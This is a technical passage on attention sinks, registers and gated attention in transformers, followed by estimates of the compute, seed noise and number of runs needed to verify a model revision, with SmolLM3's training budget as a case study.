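A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats each as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) starts with the finding that DINOv2, an image network from Meta, did well on most tasks but poorly with LOST, a method that finds objects using a network's patch activations. DINOv2's attention maps also had isolated bright spots, often in plain background, that its predecessor's maps did not have.

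The spots matched patches whose final activations were about ten times as large as those of other patches. These patches made up about 2% of the total and tended to look like their neighbours. They appeared only in the three largest versions of the network, and only after a third of the training.

Darcet and colleagues then trained simple linear models, called probes, to read information from single patches. Probes identified a patch's position 22.8% of the time for outliers and 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches. But the outlier probes were much better at classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% with an outlier patch and 17.1% with an ordinary one. The researchers hypothesised that the network had learned to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store information about the whole image, losing the local detail.

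If so, giving the network spare tokens should free the patches. Darcet and colleagues added *registers*, which are learned tokens that don't come from the image and that the network discards at the end. They trained three kinds of network with and without four registers, and adding the registers removed the outliers from all three.

Registers had a less consistent effect on performance. On one set of photographs, DINOv2's LOST score rose from 35.3 to 55.4, and that of DeiT-III, which is trained on labelled images, rose from 11.7 to 27.1. The score of OpenCLIP, which learns from images paired with text, fell from 38.8 to 37.1, although its outliers had also disappeared. ImageNet accuracy barely changed for any of the three. Registers have nevertheless become common, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer, includes four by default.

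### Registers without retraining

Adding registers this way means retraining the network from scratch. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* by intervening on the trained model. In OpenCLIP, they traced the outliers to fewer than ten neurons in one layer, which were highly active at every outlier and rarely elsewhere.

They added one blank token to the input. For each of these neurons, they copied its highest activation to the blank token and set its activation to zero on every other token. The outlier moved to the new token and the attention maps became clean. As a control, they did the same with random neurons, and this had little effect.

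On DINOv2, this raised the score for labelling image regions from 48.2 to 49.1, matching a version trained with registers. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%, compared with 86.7% for that version. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit, and test the diagnosis well, without retraining.

Jiang and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere. This lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20% when it classified images without further training. The network relied on whatever the outliers were doing, so deleting them without a replacement would have cleaned up the map but made the model less accurate.

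### Gates for language models

Qiu and colleagues gave each head a more direct way to add nothing. They multiplied its output by a gate,

o′_i = o_i ⊙ σ(x_i W),

where x_i is the current token's activations, W is a learned matrix, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes.

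They tested about 30 variants. The main comparison used the model with 15 billion weights, 2.54 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Gate on the head's output | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
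| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Separate for each head | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Cannot fall below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The separate gates added 201 million weights, but adding the same number as extra heads reduced perplexity only to 5.953. Gating also made training more stable. In one set of runs with 1.7 billion weights, the ungated model diverged at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated model trained well. Gating improved performance less in a longer test, where Qiu and colleagues trained models of that size on 3.5 trillion tokens and kept the number of weights equal. Perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130, and MMLU rose by half a point.

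The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that the sink had been holding the model back. The gate in that row can't fall below 0.5, so it can't silence a head, and the sink remained almost as strong as before. The model still got nearly half of the improvement in perplexity and more than half of the improvement on MMLU. With the shared gate, 30.1% of attention stayed on the first token, and the model got about 85% of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to non-linearity. Without a gate, a head applies two linear operations in a row, which are equivalent to a single, more limited one. A gate between them lets the head compute more. The paper reports one figure per variant, so small differences between rows may be noise.

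The gate must depend on the current input to remove the sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) confirms this in separate experiments. Gates calculated from the current activations eliminated sinks, but gates based only on a token's position or identity did not. This fits the idea that a sink works as an improvised gate, which a head uses for some inputs and not for others.

### Two mechanisms behind the same stripe

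By 2026 there were two explanations of sinks. Language-model researchers mostly treated them as a way for a head to do nothing, while Darcet and colleagues saw them as a place to store and retrieve information about the whole image. Fesser and colleagues tested whether sinks serve both purposes.

In a do-nothing sink, the sink token's value is close to zero, so the tokens that attend to it receive almost no update. In a broadcast sink, the value is of ordinary size, so the tokens that attend to it all receive roughly the same update. The attention map looks the same in both cases because it shows only the weights A_ij, not the values.

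Two measurements separate them. One is the length of the sink's value divided by the average length of the other values in that head. The other is the stable rank of the update,

stable rank = ‖U‖_F² / ‖U‖₂²,

where U has one row for each token's update, ‖U‖_F² is the sum of all its squared entries, and ‖U‖₂² is the most that a single shared direction can account for. If every token receives a multiple of the same vector, the stable rank is 1. Two equally strong, unrelated directions give 2. A stable rank near 1 isn't enough to identify a broadcast, since the tiny updates from a do-nothing sink can also be multiples of one vector. The value has to be of ordinary size as well.

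Fesser and colleagues first checked these signs in small models where the task determined the right behaviour. In one task, the head had to leave some tokens unchanged and update the rest. The tokens that needed no change gave 99.3% of their attention to a blank token, and the others gave it 1.2%. The blank token's value had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary values. Setting that value to zero left the error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error to 0.500. The attention could therefore have carried a large update, but it carried almost nothing because the blank token's value was nearly zero.

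In the other task, the model had to pick one token and add a transformed copy of it to all the others. The researchers replaced the chosen token's value in the second layer with the value of the token chosen in a different input. The outputs shifted towards the content of the other input, and the shift had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the expected change. Swapping in an ordinary value from the other input changed the outputs by about as much, but not towards the right answer.

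They then measured sinks in the largest DINOv2 network and found both types. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the usual length, while those in deeper layers had ordinary values and updates with a stable rank of about 1. Interventions on trained vision transformers supported this division:

| Change to the sink | Effect if do-nothing | Effect if broadcast |
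|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero | Small | Large |
| Use a sink's value from another image | Small | Fairly small |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large | Large |
| Remove attention to it | Large | Large |

The result for values from other images fits poorly with the storage hypothesis. If a broadcast sink carried a summary of the image, swapping in the value from a different image should have caused a large change. In the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested, the broadcast was nearly the same for every image, so it acted more like a constant. Darcet and colleagues' probes showed that outlier patches contain information about the image, but did not show that these heads pass it on.

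Fesser and colleagues also examined a DINOv2 network trained with registers. Most of the sinks were now in the registers, and both types of sink were still present. Registers clean up the patches by moving the sinks somewhere harmless, which helps a method like LOST, but the heads still work in much the same way.

### Four retrained networks

A gate gives a head another way to do nothing. Fesser and colleagues built a *global pathway* to give the network another way to broadcast. In each layer, the pathway computes a weighted average of all the tokens and adds it to each token through a small gate, so broadcasting doesn't require all the tokens to attend to a single one.

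In the small broadcasting model, adding the pathway had little effect on the sink. The most attended token in the second layer still received 91% of the attention, because the training loss did not favor the new pathway. The researchers added a penalty to the loss equal to the share of the attention update that all tokens have in common. The penalty reduced the most attended token's share of attention to 6%, with about the same error on the task.

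They then trained four large vision transformers on ImageNet for 50 epochs (passes through the data), which took roughly 110 to 170 GPU-hours each. The sink counts are averages per image. ADE20K and VOC12 test how well a model labels image regions, scored from 0 to 1 by overlap with the correct regions.

| Network | Do-nothing sinks | Broadcast sinks | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K | VOC12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
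| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.217 | 0.610 |

The gate removed the do-nothing sinks, but broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. Adding the pathway and penalty to the gated network reduced broadcast sinks from 3.80 to 0.53. Qiu and colleagues could have missed a similar shift in language models, because their main measure covers only attention to the first token.

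Of the four networks, the one with the pathway and penalty but no gate had the fewest sinks and the worst score on all three tests, so a developer who chose by counting sinks would have picked the worst network. Removing a symptom shows that the revision changed the mechanism behind it, but only a separate performance test can show whether the model improved.

The smaller differences in the table are not reliable, because Fesser and colleagues trained each network only once. The error ranges in their paper cover only repeated training of the probes. In a separate experiment, they trained six other variants with three seeds each, and the baseline's scores there had a standard deviation of 0.006 on ADE20K and 0.016 on VOC12. The fully revised network beats the baseline by 0.005 on ADE20K and 0.009 on VOC12, which could easily be chance. The drop with the pathway and penalty alone is far larger.

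In the repeated experiment, which used three seeds, the average score on VOC12 rose from 0.438 for the baseline to 0.480 with gates, 0.499 with registers and 0.522 with both. In the table above, gating slightly lowered the score on the same test. The two experiments differ in training length and in how the probes were trained, but the one with three seeds deserves more weight. On ImageNet, gating added only about 0.15 percentage points.

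The cause of the large drop is also uncertain. None of these four networks had the pathway without the penalty, so the penalty may have caused the drop. LayerScale, a learned multiplier on each layer's output, also started at 1 in the penalised networks and 0.0001 in the other two. The fully revised network matched the baseline despite starting at 1, so that setting alone doesn't cause a large drop, but nobody trained a baseline with it.

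The researchers changed LayerScale because, in pilot runs at the low setting, training reduced the penalty mostly by adjusting the multipliers and left the attention pattern much as it was. With an earlier form of the penalty, a network could lower it by shrinking the whole output of attention. When the researchers applied that form to partly trained networks, ImageNet accuracy fell from 66% to below 3% within one epoch.

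The count of do-nothing sinks also depends on the definition. Fesser and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if at least 90% of tokens gave at least half their attention to the same token. Even by this rule, the baseline had about one do-nothing sink for every 1,500 heads examined, so removing them could hardly have made much difference. If the rule requires every token to give that much attention, the baseline had at most 0.02 do-nothing sinks per image, which left the gate almost nothing to remove. Broadcast sinks increased under every definition they tried.

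### Gating with long texts

The strongest argument for gating in language models comes from tests on long inputs. Qiu and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights to handle 32,000 tokens, then used a method called YaRN to extend the limit to 128,000 without further training. They tested the models on RULER, a set of tasks that includes finding facts in long texts.

| Text length | Before stretching: no gate | Before stretching: gate | After stretching: no gate | After stretching: gate |
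|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before stretching, the gate made almost no difference at 32,000 tokens, even though the ungated model presumably still had its sink. The gated model mainly has an advantage because it tolerates the stretching better. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an ungated model relies on sinks to adjust its attention, and that this stops working when YaRN changes the position encoding, but they acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) proposes another cause, that a sink at the first token restricts the form of the rest of the attention calculation and makes the other tokens harder to tell apart.

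Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, examined how a gate weakens a sink. When many tokens attend to the same one, their updates vary together, which creates a strong shared pattern. The researchers measured how much of each pattern's strength remained after the gate, ignoring any uniform shrinking. In a gated model with about a billion weights, the patterns most closely aligned with sinks kept 74% of their strength, and the least aligned kept 94.5%. When the researchers replaced each gate with its average over all entries, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%. The gate therefore seems to work by scaling entries of the output by different amounts, and not just by shrinking the head's whole output. It also reduces the gradient that reaches the sink's value during training, which may be why gated models develop fewer extreme activations. Kim and colleagues used texts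 of 512 tokens, so their analysis explains the weaker sinks better than it explains the results at 128,000 tokens.

Nobody has yet shown what gating does to sinks at a million tokens. Kimi K3 has gated layers and a limit of that length, but only its benchmark scores have been published, not measurements of its sinks, according to Rizwan and colleagues. Their experiment doesn't answer the question either, because they trained their models on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on at most 768. Gating reduced the average attention on the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, but the ungated runs ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so Rizwan and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Their gates were still mostly open after a short training run, with an average value of 0.686, against 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model. A developer who tried gating in a small, briefly trained model could wrongly conclude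 that it doesn't work.

### A household robot

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, diagnosed a problem from attention maps and revised the model they were preparing for a competition in which simulated robots do housework. To understand the model's failures, they mapped where it attended in its three camera images. The same few cells received high attention in every camera and every frame, whatever the robot was doing.

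They traced this to the position embeddings, the learned vectors that the image encoder uses to locate each patch. A few had become extremely large, including one with a length of 313, compared with an average of 22. The 12 most attended cells received 31.9% of all attention to the images.

The team added registers for each camera, spare tokens elsewhere in the model, and a learnable sink in every attention layer of its two transformers. Early in the main training run, the registers had barely changed and the same cells still attracted the attention, probably because the existing weights already provided a working solution. During training, the team then copied the position embeddings of the most attended cells into the registers and gave each of those cells the average embedding of its neighbours. The loss rose but recovered within a few hundred steps, and the attention maps began to follow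 the objects and the robot's grippers.

This is fairly good evidence that the oversized embeddings caused the pattern, since adding registers did not remove it and moving the embeddings did. It is not much evidence about whether the robot got better at housework. The model's score on the 50 tasks it shared with the previous year's competition rose from 0.260 to 0.371, but the team had also trained it for longer and changed how it represented tasks and movements. Larchenko and colleagues did not test the registers and sinks separately, and they write that they have no evidence of a higher success rate, only of easier debugging. A direct test would have been to continue training from the weights saved just before the edit, with and without the edit, and compare the two robots on the same tasks.

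## What one verification cycle costs

Testing Larchenko and colleagues' edit directly would have required more training, and such comparisons usually take far more compute than the diagnosis that led to them. A developer can estimate the total in advance by multiplying the compute for one training run by the number of runs in each comparison and the number of hypotheses that will probably need testing.

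### The compute for one run

A common estimate for transformers is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass needs about twice as many, which makes 6 in total. If a model uses only some of its weights on each token, N counts only those. The estimate leaves out the calculation of attention scores, so it is too low for long texts.

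Dividing by the speed of the hardware gives the time:

GPU-hours = C / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600).

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour, and utilisation is the share of its peak speed that the processor achieves. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H800, the same as the more common H100. They assume 15% to 35% utilisation in the main phase of training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

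When Hugging Face was designing SmolLM3, its standard small test was a model with 1 billion weights, trained on 45 billion tokens. It ran on eight H100s, each processing 42,000 tokens per second, so one run took

45,000,000,000 / (8 × 42,000) ≈ 134,000 seconds ≈ 37 hours,

or about 300 GPU-hours. At Denain and Wu's prices, that is $450 to $900. The formula gives 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations for this run, so each processor was working at about a quarter of its peak speed.

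| Training run | Operations (6 × N × D) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, 45 billion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | about 300 |
| 3 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²¹ | about 2,000 |
| SmolLM3's main run: 3 billion weights, 11 trillion tokens | 2.0 × 10²³ | 276,480 |

The middle row shows the longer type of test that Hugging Face ran at SmolLM3's full size, with GPU-hours calculated from the main run's speed. The figure for the main run comes from Hugging Face's budget and includes some downtime. *SmolLM3* (2025), Hugging Face's post announcing the model, reports 24 days of training, compared with 30 in the budget. Downtime probably accounts for most of the difference.

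### Why a run is slow

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps have to run one after another. The small test needs about 29,000 steps at just under five seconds each, which takes 37 hours. More processors can shorten each step by splitting its batch of examples. The batch has 384 sequences, so 384 processors could take one each, which in theory would cut the run to about 47 minutes. In practice, the processors have to combine their gradients after every step, and this takes a larger share of the time as each processor has less to calculate. A larger batch would keep more processors busy, but it also changes how the model learns, so the developer might have to adjust the learning rate again.

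Stopping early doesn't always help either, because some abilities appear late. Hugging Face notes that models early in training do badly on questions with lettered answers, even when they assign a higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the alternatives. The team therefore compared those probabilities in its short tests. It left school mathematics and programming out of the tests on models with 1 billion weights and included them only at 3 billion.

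*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how well benchmarks separate models at different scales. It divided the spread of scores among comparable models by the noise, which is the variation between the last checkpoints (saved copies) of a single training run. For one set of 500 mathematics problems, the ratio was 0.91 for models with about 1.5 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens, so the best and worst models differed by less than the noise. At 7 billion weights, the ratio was 4.45. A developer trying to fix a model's mathematics could run the smaller experiment many times and still learn very little from that benchmark.

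A changed architecture may also need new settings before a comparison is fair. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) found in preliminary runs that the best learning rate was 0.002 with the AdamW optimizer and 0.016 with Muon. Trying five learning rates for a new design adds about 1,500 GPU-hours to the small test.

Some researchers don't have enough compute to both tune a model and repeat each training run. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on training one model across loosely connected machines, reports a single seed for each configuration because its authors chose to use their compute for tuning. This is reasonable when a badly chosen learning rate could worsen results by more than the variation between seeds, but a small improvement measured with one seed may be noise.

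### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the revised model's loss is lower than the original's by δ on average, and that the loss of either model varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. If δ equals σ, the developer needs 16 runs of each version, or 32 in all. With the small test, those runs take about 9,500 GPU-hours and cost $14,000 to $29,000. They would take 50 days on a single machine with eight GPUs.

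The same 32 runs with 3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens each would use about 65,000 GPU-hours. Hugging Face used 69,120 GPU-hours on all its tests before and during SmolLM3's main training phase, so it can't have repeated many of them this often. If a team runs each version only once, the formula gives δ ≈ 4σ, which means the team can reliably detect only differences of at least about four times the seed noise.

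Setting δ equal to σ is an assumption, but several recent papers have measured σ. Sengupta trained 16 configurations of a small language model, each with two seeds, plus some extra repeats, and estimated a standard deviation of 0.0036 in the final loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 for a model with 300 million weights when both the starting weights and the data order varied. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072, so fixing one seed removes little of the noise. *SPICE* cites a study of models with 134 million weights in which the standard deviation was at most 0.011.

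The table applies the formula to a loss difference of 0.01, which changes perplexity by about 1%. Tao and colleagues found about the same difference between their 7-billion-weight models with and without QK-norm.

| Source | Weights | σ | Runs per version to detect 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sengupta | 51 million in use per token | 0.0036 | 2 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 0.0082 | 11 |
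| Study cited in *SPICE* | 134 million | up to 0.011 | up to 19 |

The first row is a little optimistic, because the formula treats σ as known and two runs give only a rough estimate of it. The number of runs needed depends even more on the size of the effect than on the noise. In Sengupta's experiment, replacing ordinary layers with groups of small expert layers lowered the loss by 0.098, enough to detect with one pair of runs. Adding an attention gate changed the loss by 0.0018, and confirming a difference that small would take about 63 runs of each version.

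Developers can reduce the noise by giving both versions the same seeds and data order and comparing the results in pairs. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports paired comparisons with three seeds at up to 3.1 billion weights. At that size, three seeds were enough to rule out an improvement of more than 0.0025 from one of the constraints it tested. The paper also notes that independent repeats are uncommon at this scale. In one of its settings, at 1.3 billion weights, one of the three seeds diverged. A developer who had run only that seed might have concluded that the method didn't work.

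Benchmark scores are often noisier than the loss. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes repeating the last 10% of a training run on three different sets of data. The average over ten tasks stayed between 55.5% and 55.7%, but one science test ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%. The three runs shared the first 90% of their training, so fully separate runs would probably have differed more. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a revision improved a model's ability to retrieve exact text with two seeds and made it worse with the third, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

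Noise can be much greater when a model learns from little data. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts an image model to new detection tasks from a few examples. Across three seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the score, and on one dataset the scores ranged from 6.81 to 14.97. With that much noise, detecting a 10% improvement would take about 120 runs of each version, although each run is far shorter than a language model's full training.

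The error bars usually put on benchmark scores reflect only the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes further training of a language model, gives this margin as 3.4 percentage points for its 1,000 questions. The variation between training runs was about twice as large. The researchers had been comparing training methods as though repeating a method would give the same score.

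Measuring seed noise properly takes a lot of compute. Heineman and colleagues used 23,000 GPU-hours to train 20 models with 1 billion weights each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. They also found that the benchmarks whose scores varied most across the last checkpoints of a single run were mostly the ones that varied most between seeds (R² was 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer can therefore use those checkpoints to identify and avoid the noisiest benchmarks without any extra training.

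Even many repeats may not settle whether a change helps. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) tested a penalty on sudden changes in a model's last layers, using ten seeds and a model with 170 million weights. The improvement had a p-value of 0.034, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it would not be significant after correcting for a test of even one other change.

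### The price of wrong guesses

The calculation so far covers one hypothesis. If each hypothesis has an independent probability p of being right, a developer who tests them one at a time needs 1/p cycles on average to find a correct one. With p = 0.2, that is five cycles. The number varies a lot. There is a 33% chance that the first five guesses are all wrong and an 11% chance that the first ten are.

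Every hypothesis can use the same baseline runs as long as nothing else changes. Five cycles then need 16 baseline runs and 80 runs of revised models, or about 28,600 GPU-hours with the small test. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 would reduce the expected number of cycles from five to two and save about 14,300 GPU-hours. This saving is the main reason to intervene on the trained model first, since most intervention tests take minutes.

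A test with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement misses one in five. If the developer abandons a correct hypothesis after an unlucky result, the expected number of cycles rises to 1 / (0.2 × 0.8), or about six. False alarms matter less. Out of 100 hypotheses, 20 would be right and 16 of those would pass the test, along with about 2 of the 80 wrong ones.

Treating guesses as independent overestimates the number of tests needed when the developer has a complete list of possible causes. If exactly one of five equally likely causes is responsible, each failed test makes the remaining causes more likely, and the developer needs fewer than three tests on average. Assuming independence underestimates the number when several guesses share the same mistaken basis, for example when they all came from one misleading saliency map.

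Running tests in parallel saves time but usually uses more compute. If the developer tests five hypotheses at once, there is a 67% chance that at least one is right, so finding a right one takes about 1.5 rounds on average. With the small test and enough processors, that takes about 55 hours, compared with 186 hours for testing one at a time. But the developer tests 7.4 hypotheses on average instead of 5, because the other tests in a round continue even if one hypothesis is right. The total rises from 28,600 to about 40,000 GPU-hours, and each round occupies more than 600 processors.

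| Work | Can it run in parallel? |
|---|---|
| Repeats with different seeds | Yes |
| Several learning rates for a new design | Yes, but the final comparison has to wait for the best rate |
| Competing explanations of one failure | Yes, against a shared baseline |
| A revision that builds on an earlier one | No, because the developer first has to know whether the earlier one worked |
| A second guess prompted by how the first one failed | No |
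| A full-length run to check late abilities | Possible, but the developer may waste a long run on a change that a short one would have ruled out |

Hugging Face mostly tested changes in sequence. When a change helped, the team added it to the baseline and tested the next change against the new baseline. This accounts for earlier changes, but each test has to wait for the previous one to finish.

Sengupta instead tested five changes together. Turning each change on or off gives 32 possible combinations, and he chose 16 in which each change was on half the time. He ran each combination with two seeds, for 32 runs in total. He could then use the same runs to test all five changes, comparing the 16 runs with a given change against the 16 without it. Testing each change separately with the same precision would have taken 96 runs.

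In a single run, adding the attention gate alone to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019, but its average effect over the 16 combinations was close to zero. A developer who had tested the gate alone might have expected the same gain in the full design. Sengupta had narrowed other layers to keep the number of weights similar, so the experiment doesn't contradict the benefits that Qiu and colleagues found for gating.

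Testing only 16 combinations can't separate every effect. For instance, the average for the gate also includes any joint effect of the other four changes, and repeating the same combinations doesn't remove this ambiguity. The method is also suited to testing a list of changes the developer already has, not to a search in which each failure suggests the next idea.

Bugs can waste a cycle too. Sengupta found that some of his code let the model use information from the next token, which it was supposed to predict. The loss was very low, so a developer could have mistaken the bug for a great improvement. Tests on narrower models missed it, and he found it only when he altered future tokens in a model of the actual width.

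### SmolLM3's budget and restart

Hugging Face is unusual in publishing what its tests cost as well as the final run.

| Work on SmolLM3 | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 276,480 | 63% |
| Tests for the main training phase | 69,120 | 16% |
| Tests for the later phases | 46,080 | 11% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 11% |
| Total | 437,760 | 100% |

At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $0.7 million to $1.3 million. The tests, restart and debugging together used 58% as much compute as the main run. There were more than 100 tests, so they averaged at most about 1,150 GPU-hours each.

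The seeding fault that forced Hugging Face to restart after a trillion tokens was the fourth problem of the launch. The first three were easier to trace because their symptoms appeared quickly. Training speed collapsed within hours of the start. The drops coincided with slow disk reads, and the engineers found that the shared storage was running out of room and moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset elsewhere. They copied the data to each machine's own disks, but the sharp drops continued.

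They then ran the job on one machine at a time and saw the same drops on each, which ruled out faulty hardware. Reducing the planned number of steps from 3.2 million to 32,000 made the drops smaller. This pointed to the data loader, which built an index that grew with the number of steps. The engineers replaced the loader with the one they had used for SmolLM2, the model's predecessor. Speed returned to normal, but the loss became noisier because the replacement read long documents in order and could fill a whole batch with one bad file. Shuffling the data in advance took about an hour and solved the problem.

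The fourth symptom, weak benchmark scores, appeared after about two days of training. The engineers noticed it only because they had kept SmolLM2's scores from the same stage. Their earlier tests on models with 3 billion weights could not have revealed the fault, because all of them used tensor parallelism. Both versions in each comparison had the same badly chosen starting weights, so the differences between them still made sense.

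The engineers found the bug and corrected the seeds within a day of noticing the gap. Afterward, they also trained the old and new designs at 3 billion weights and confirmed that the new one was better.

Hugging Face restarted because the model seemed likely to end up no better than SmolLM2 while taking almost twice as much compute to train, whereas Marin could repair its model partway through training. A trillion tokens is an eleventh of the main run, or about 25,000 GPU-hours, so discarded training probably accounts for more than half of the 46,080 GPU-hours in the last row of the budget. Testing tensor parallelism before the launch, by training two models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, would have used about 2,300 GPU-hours. That would have been worthwhile if there was more than about a 5% chance of finding a fault that wasted this much compute, but the team had not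 thought of tensor parallelism as something to test.

### How much laboratories spend on experiments

Frontier companies seem to use a much larger share of their compute outside the final run than Hugging Face did. Denain and Wu, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, compared the estimated cost of released models' final training runs with each company's total spending on R&D compute.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
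|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77% to 90% of spending is an upper limit for experiments, because it also includes generating training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of computation than of spending, because they often leave processors idle between runs or after failures.

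The estimates are rough. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion as one year's portion of research compute costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, for a total of $5 billion. Three years would make the total $6 billion and lower the share for final runs to about 8%. For MiniMax, about 40% of the estimated training cost comes from one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving that model out lowers MiniMax's share for final runs to about 12%. None of these uncertainties seems large enough to make final runs the majority of spending.

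SmolLM3's final run took 63% of its budget, but that share isn't quite comparable with the companies' because Hugging Face started from a recipe that had already worked and counted only what went into one model. The companies' totals include research for models that may come years later.

Spending on experiments also limits how much a laboratory gains from having more ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

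progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labour includes work by people and by AI, and compute is what the laboratory uses for research and development. Doubling the labour alone would speed up progress by 46%, and a tenfold increase would speed it up about 3.5 times. The exponents are assumptions, but the general point fits the calculations above. If a developer already has more hypotheses than processors to test them, a better way of choosing among them is worth more than a longer list.

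### When retraining takes seconds

Hardly any of this applies to a small table of data. Abbas and colleagues' bladder cancer model used 18 features from 435 patients, and an ordinary laptop can probably train it in a few seconds. A developer could run 16 repeats of each version in a minute or two, or test every hypothesis on the list without ranking them first.

But more repeats would not have settled whether the constrained model was more accurate. The data contain so few recurrences that the standard error of each model's AUC is about 0.03, six times the difference between the two AUCs. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of patients. Retraining with a different seed doesn't add patients, so a more precise answer would require data from another trial.

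Domain knowledge is often harder to obtain than compute or data. For example, no amount of retraining would have exposed the danger in the pneumonia model's rule about asthma.

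## Testing a revision in stages, from cheap checks to acceptance

Few developers can afford a full training run for every revision, so it makes more sense to start with the cheapest test that could rule a revision out and run longer tests only if it passes. But every cheap test leaves out part of the full run, and it will miss any fault in that part.

| Test | Typical compute | What it keeps from the full run | What it can miss |
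|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | Minutes on one GPU | The trained network and real data | Anything the earlier layers have discarded |
| Synthetic task | Minutes to hours | The new component and one ability | Whether that ability limits the real model |
| Small proxy run | Hours to a few hundred GPU-hours | The whole design, trained from scratch | Effects that depend on size or length |
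| Transplant into trained weights | Under 2% of the original training in one study | Full size and most of the weights | How the component would develop if trained from the start |
| Warm start | Often a few per cent | Full size and all the reusable weights | The same, because the old weights already suit the old design |
| Short run at full size | About 1% for SmolLM3 | Size and design | Abilities and faults that appear late |

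### Tests that take minutes or hours

The last layer of an image classifier is usually a simple linear one. If h(x) stands for the activations that reach it for image x, the network's output is

p(class | x) = softmax(W · h(x) + b),

where W and b are the layer's weights. A developer can run each photograph through the network once, save h(x), and fit only W and b to new data.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed how much this can achieve in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that match the type of bird in 95% of the training images. An ordinary network got about 75% right on its worst combination of bird and background. Refitting the last layer on a small set with balanced backgrounds raised this to about 93%, so the earlier layers already represented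 the birds well enough. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from about 98% to 94%. Some loss is expected because the background is a useful clue when it nearly always matches the bird.

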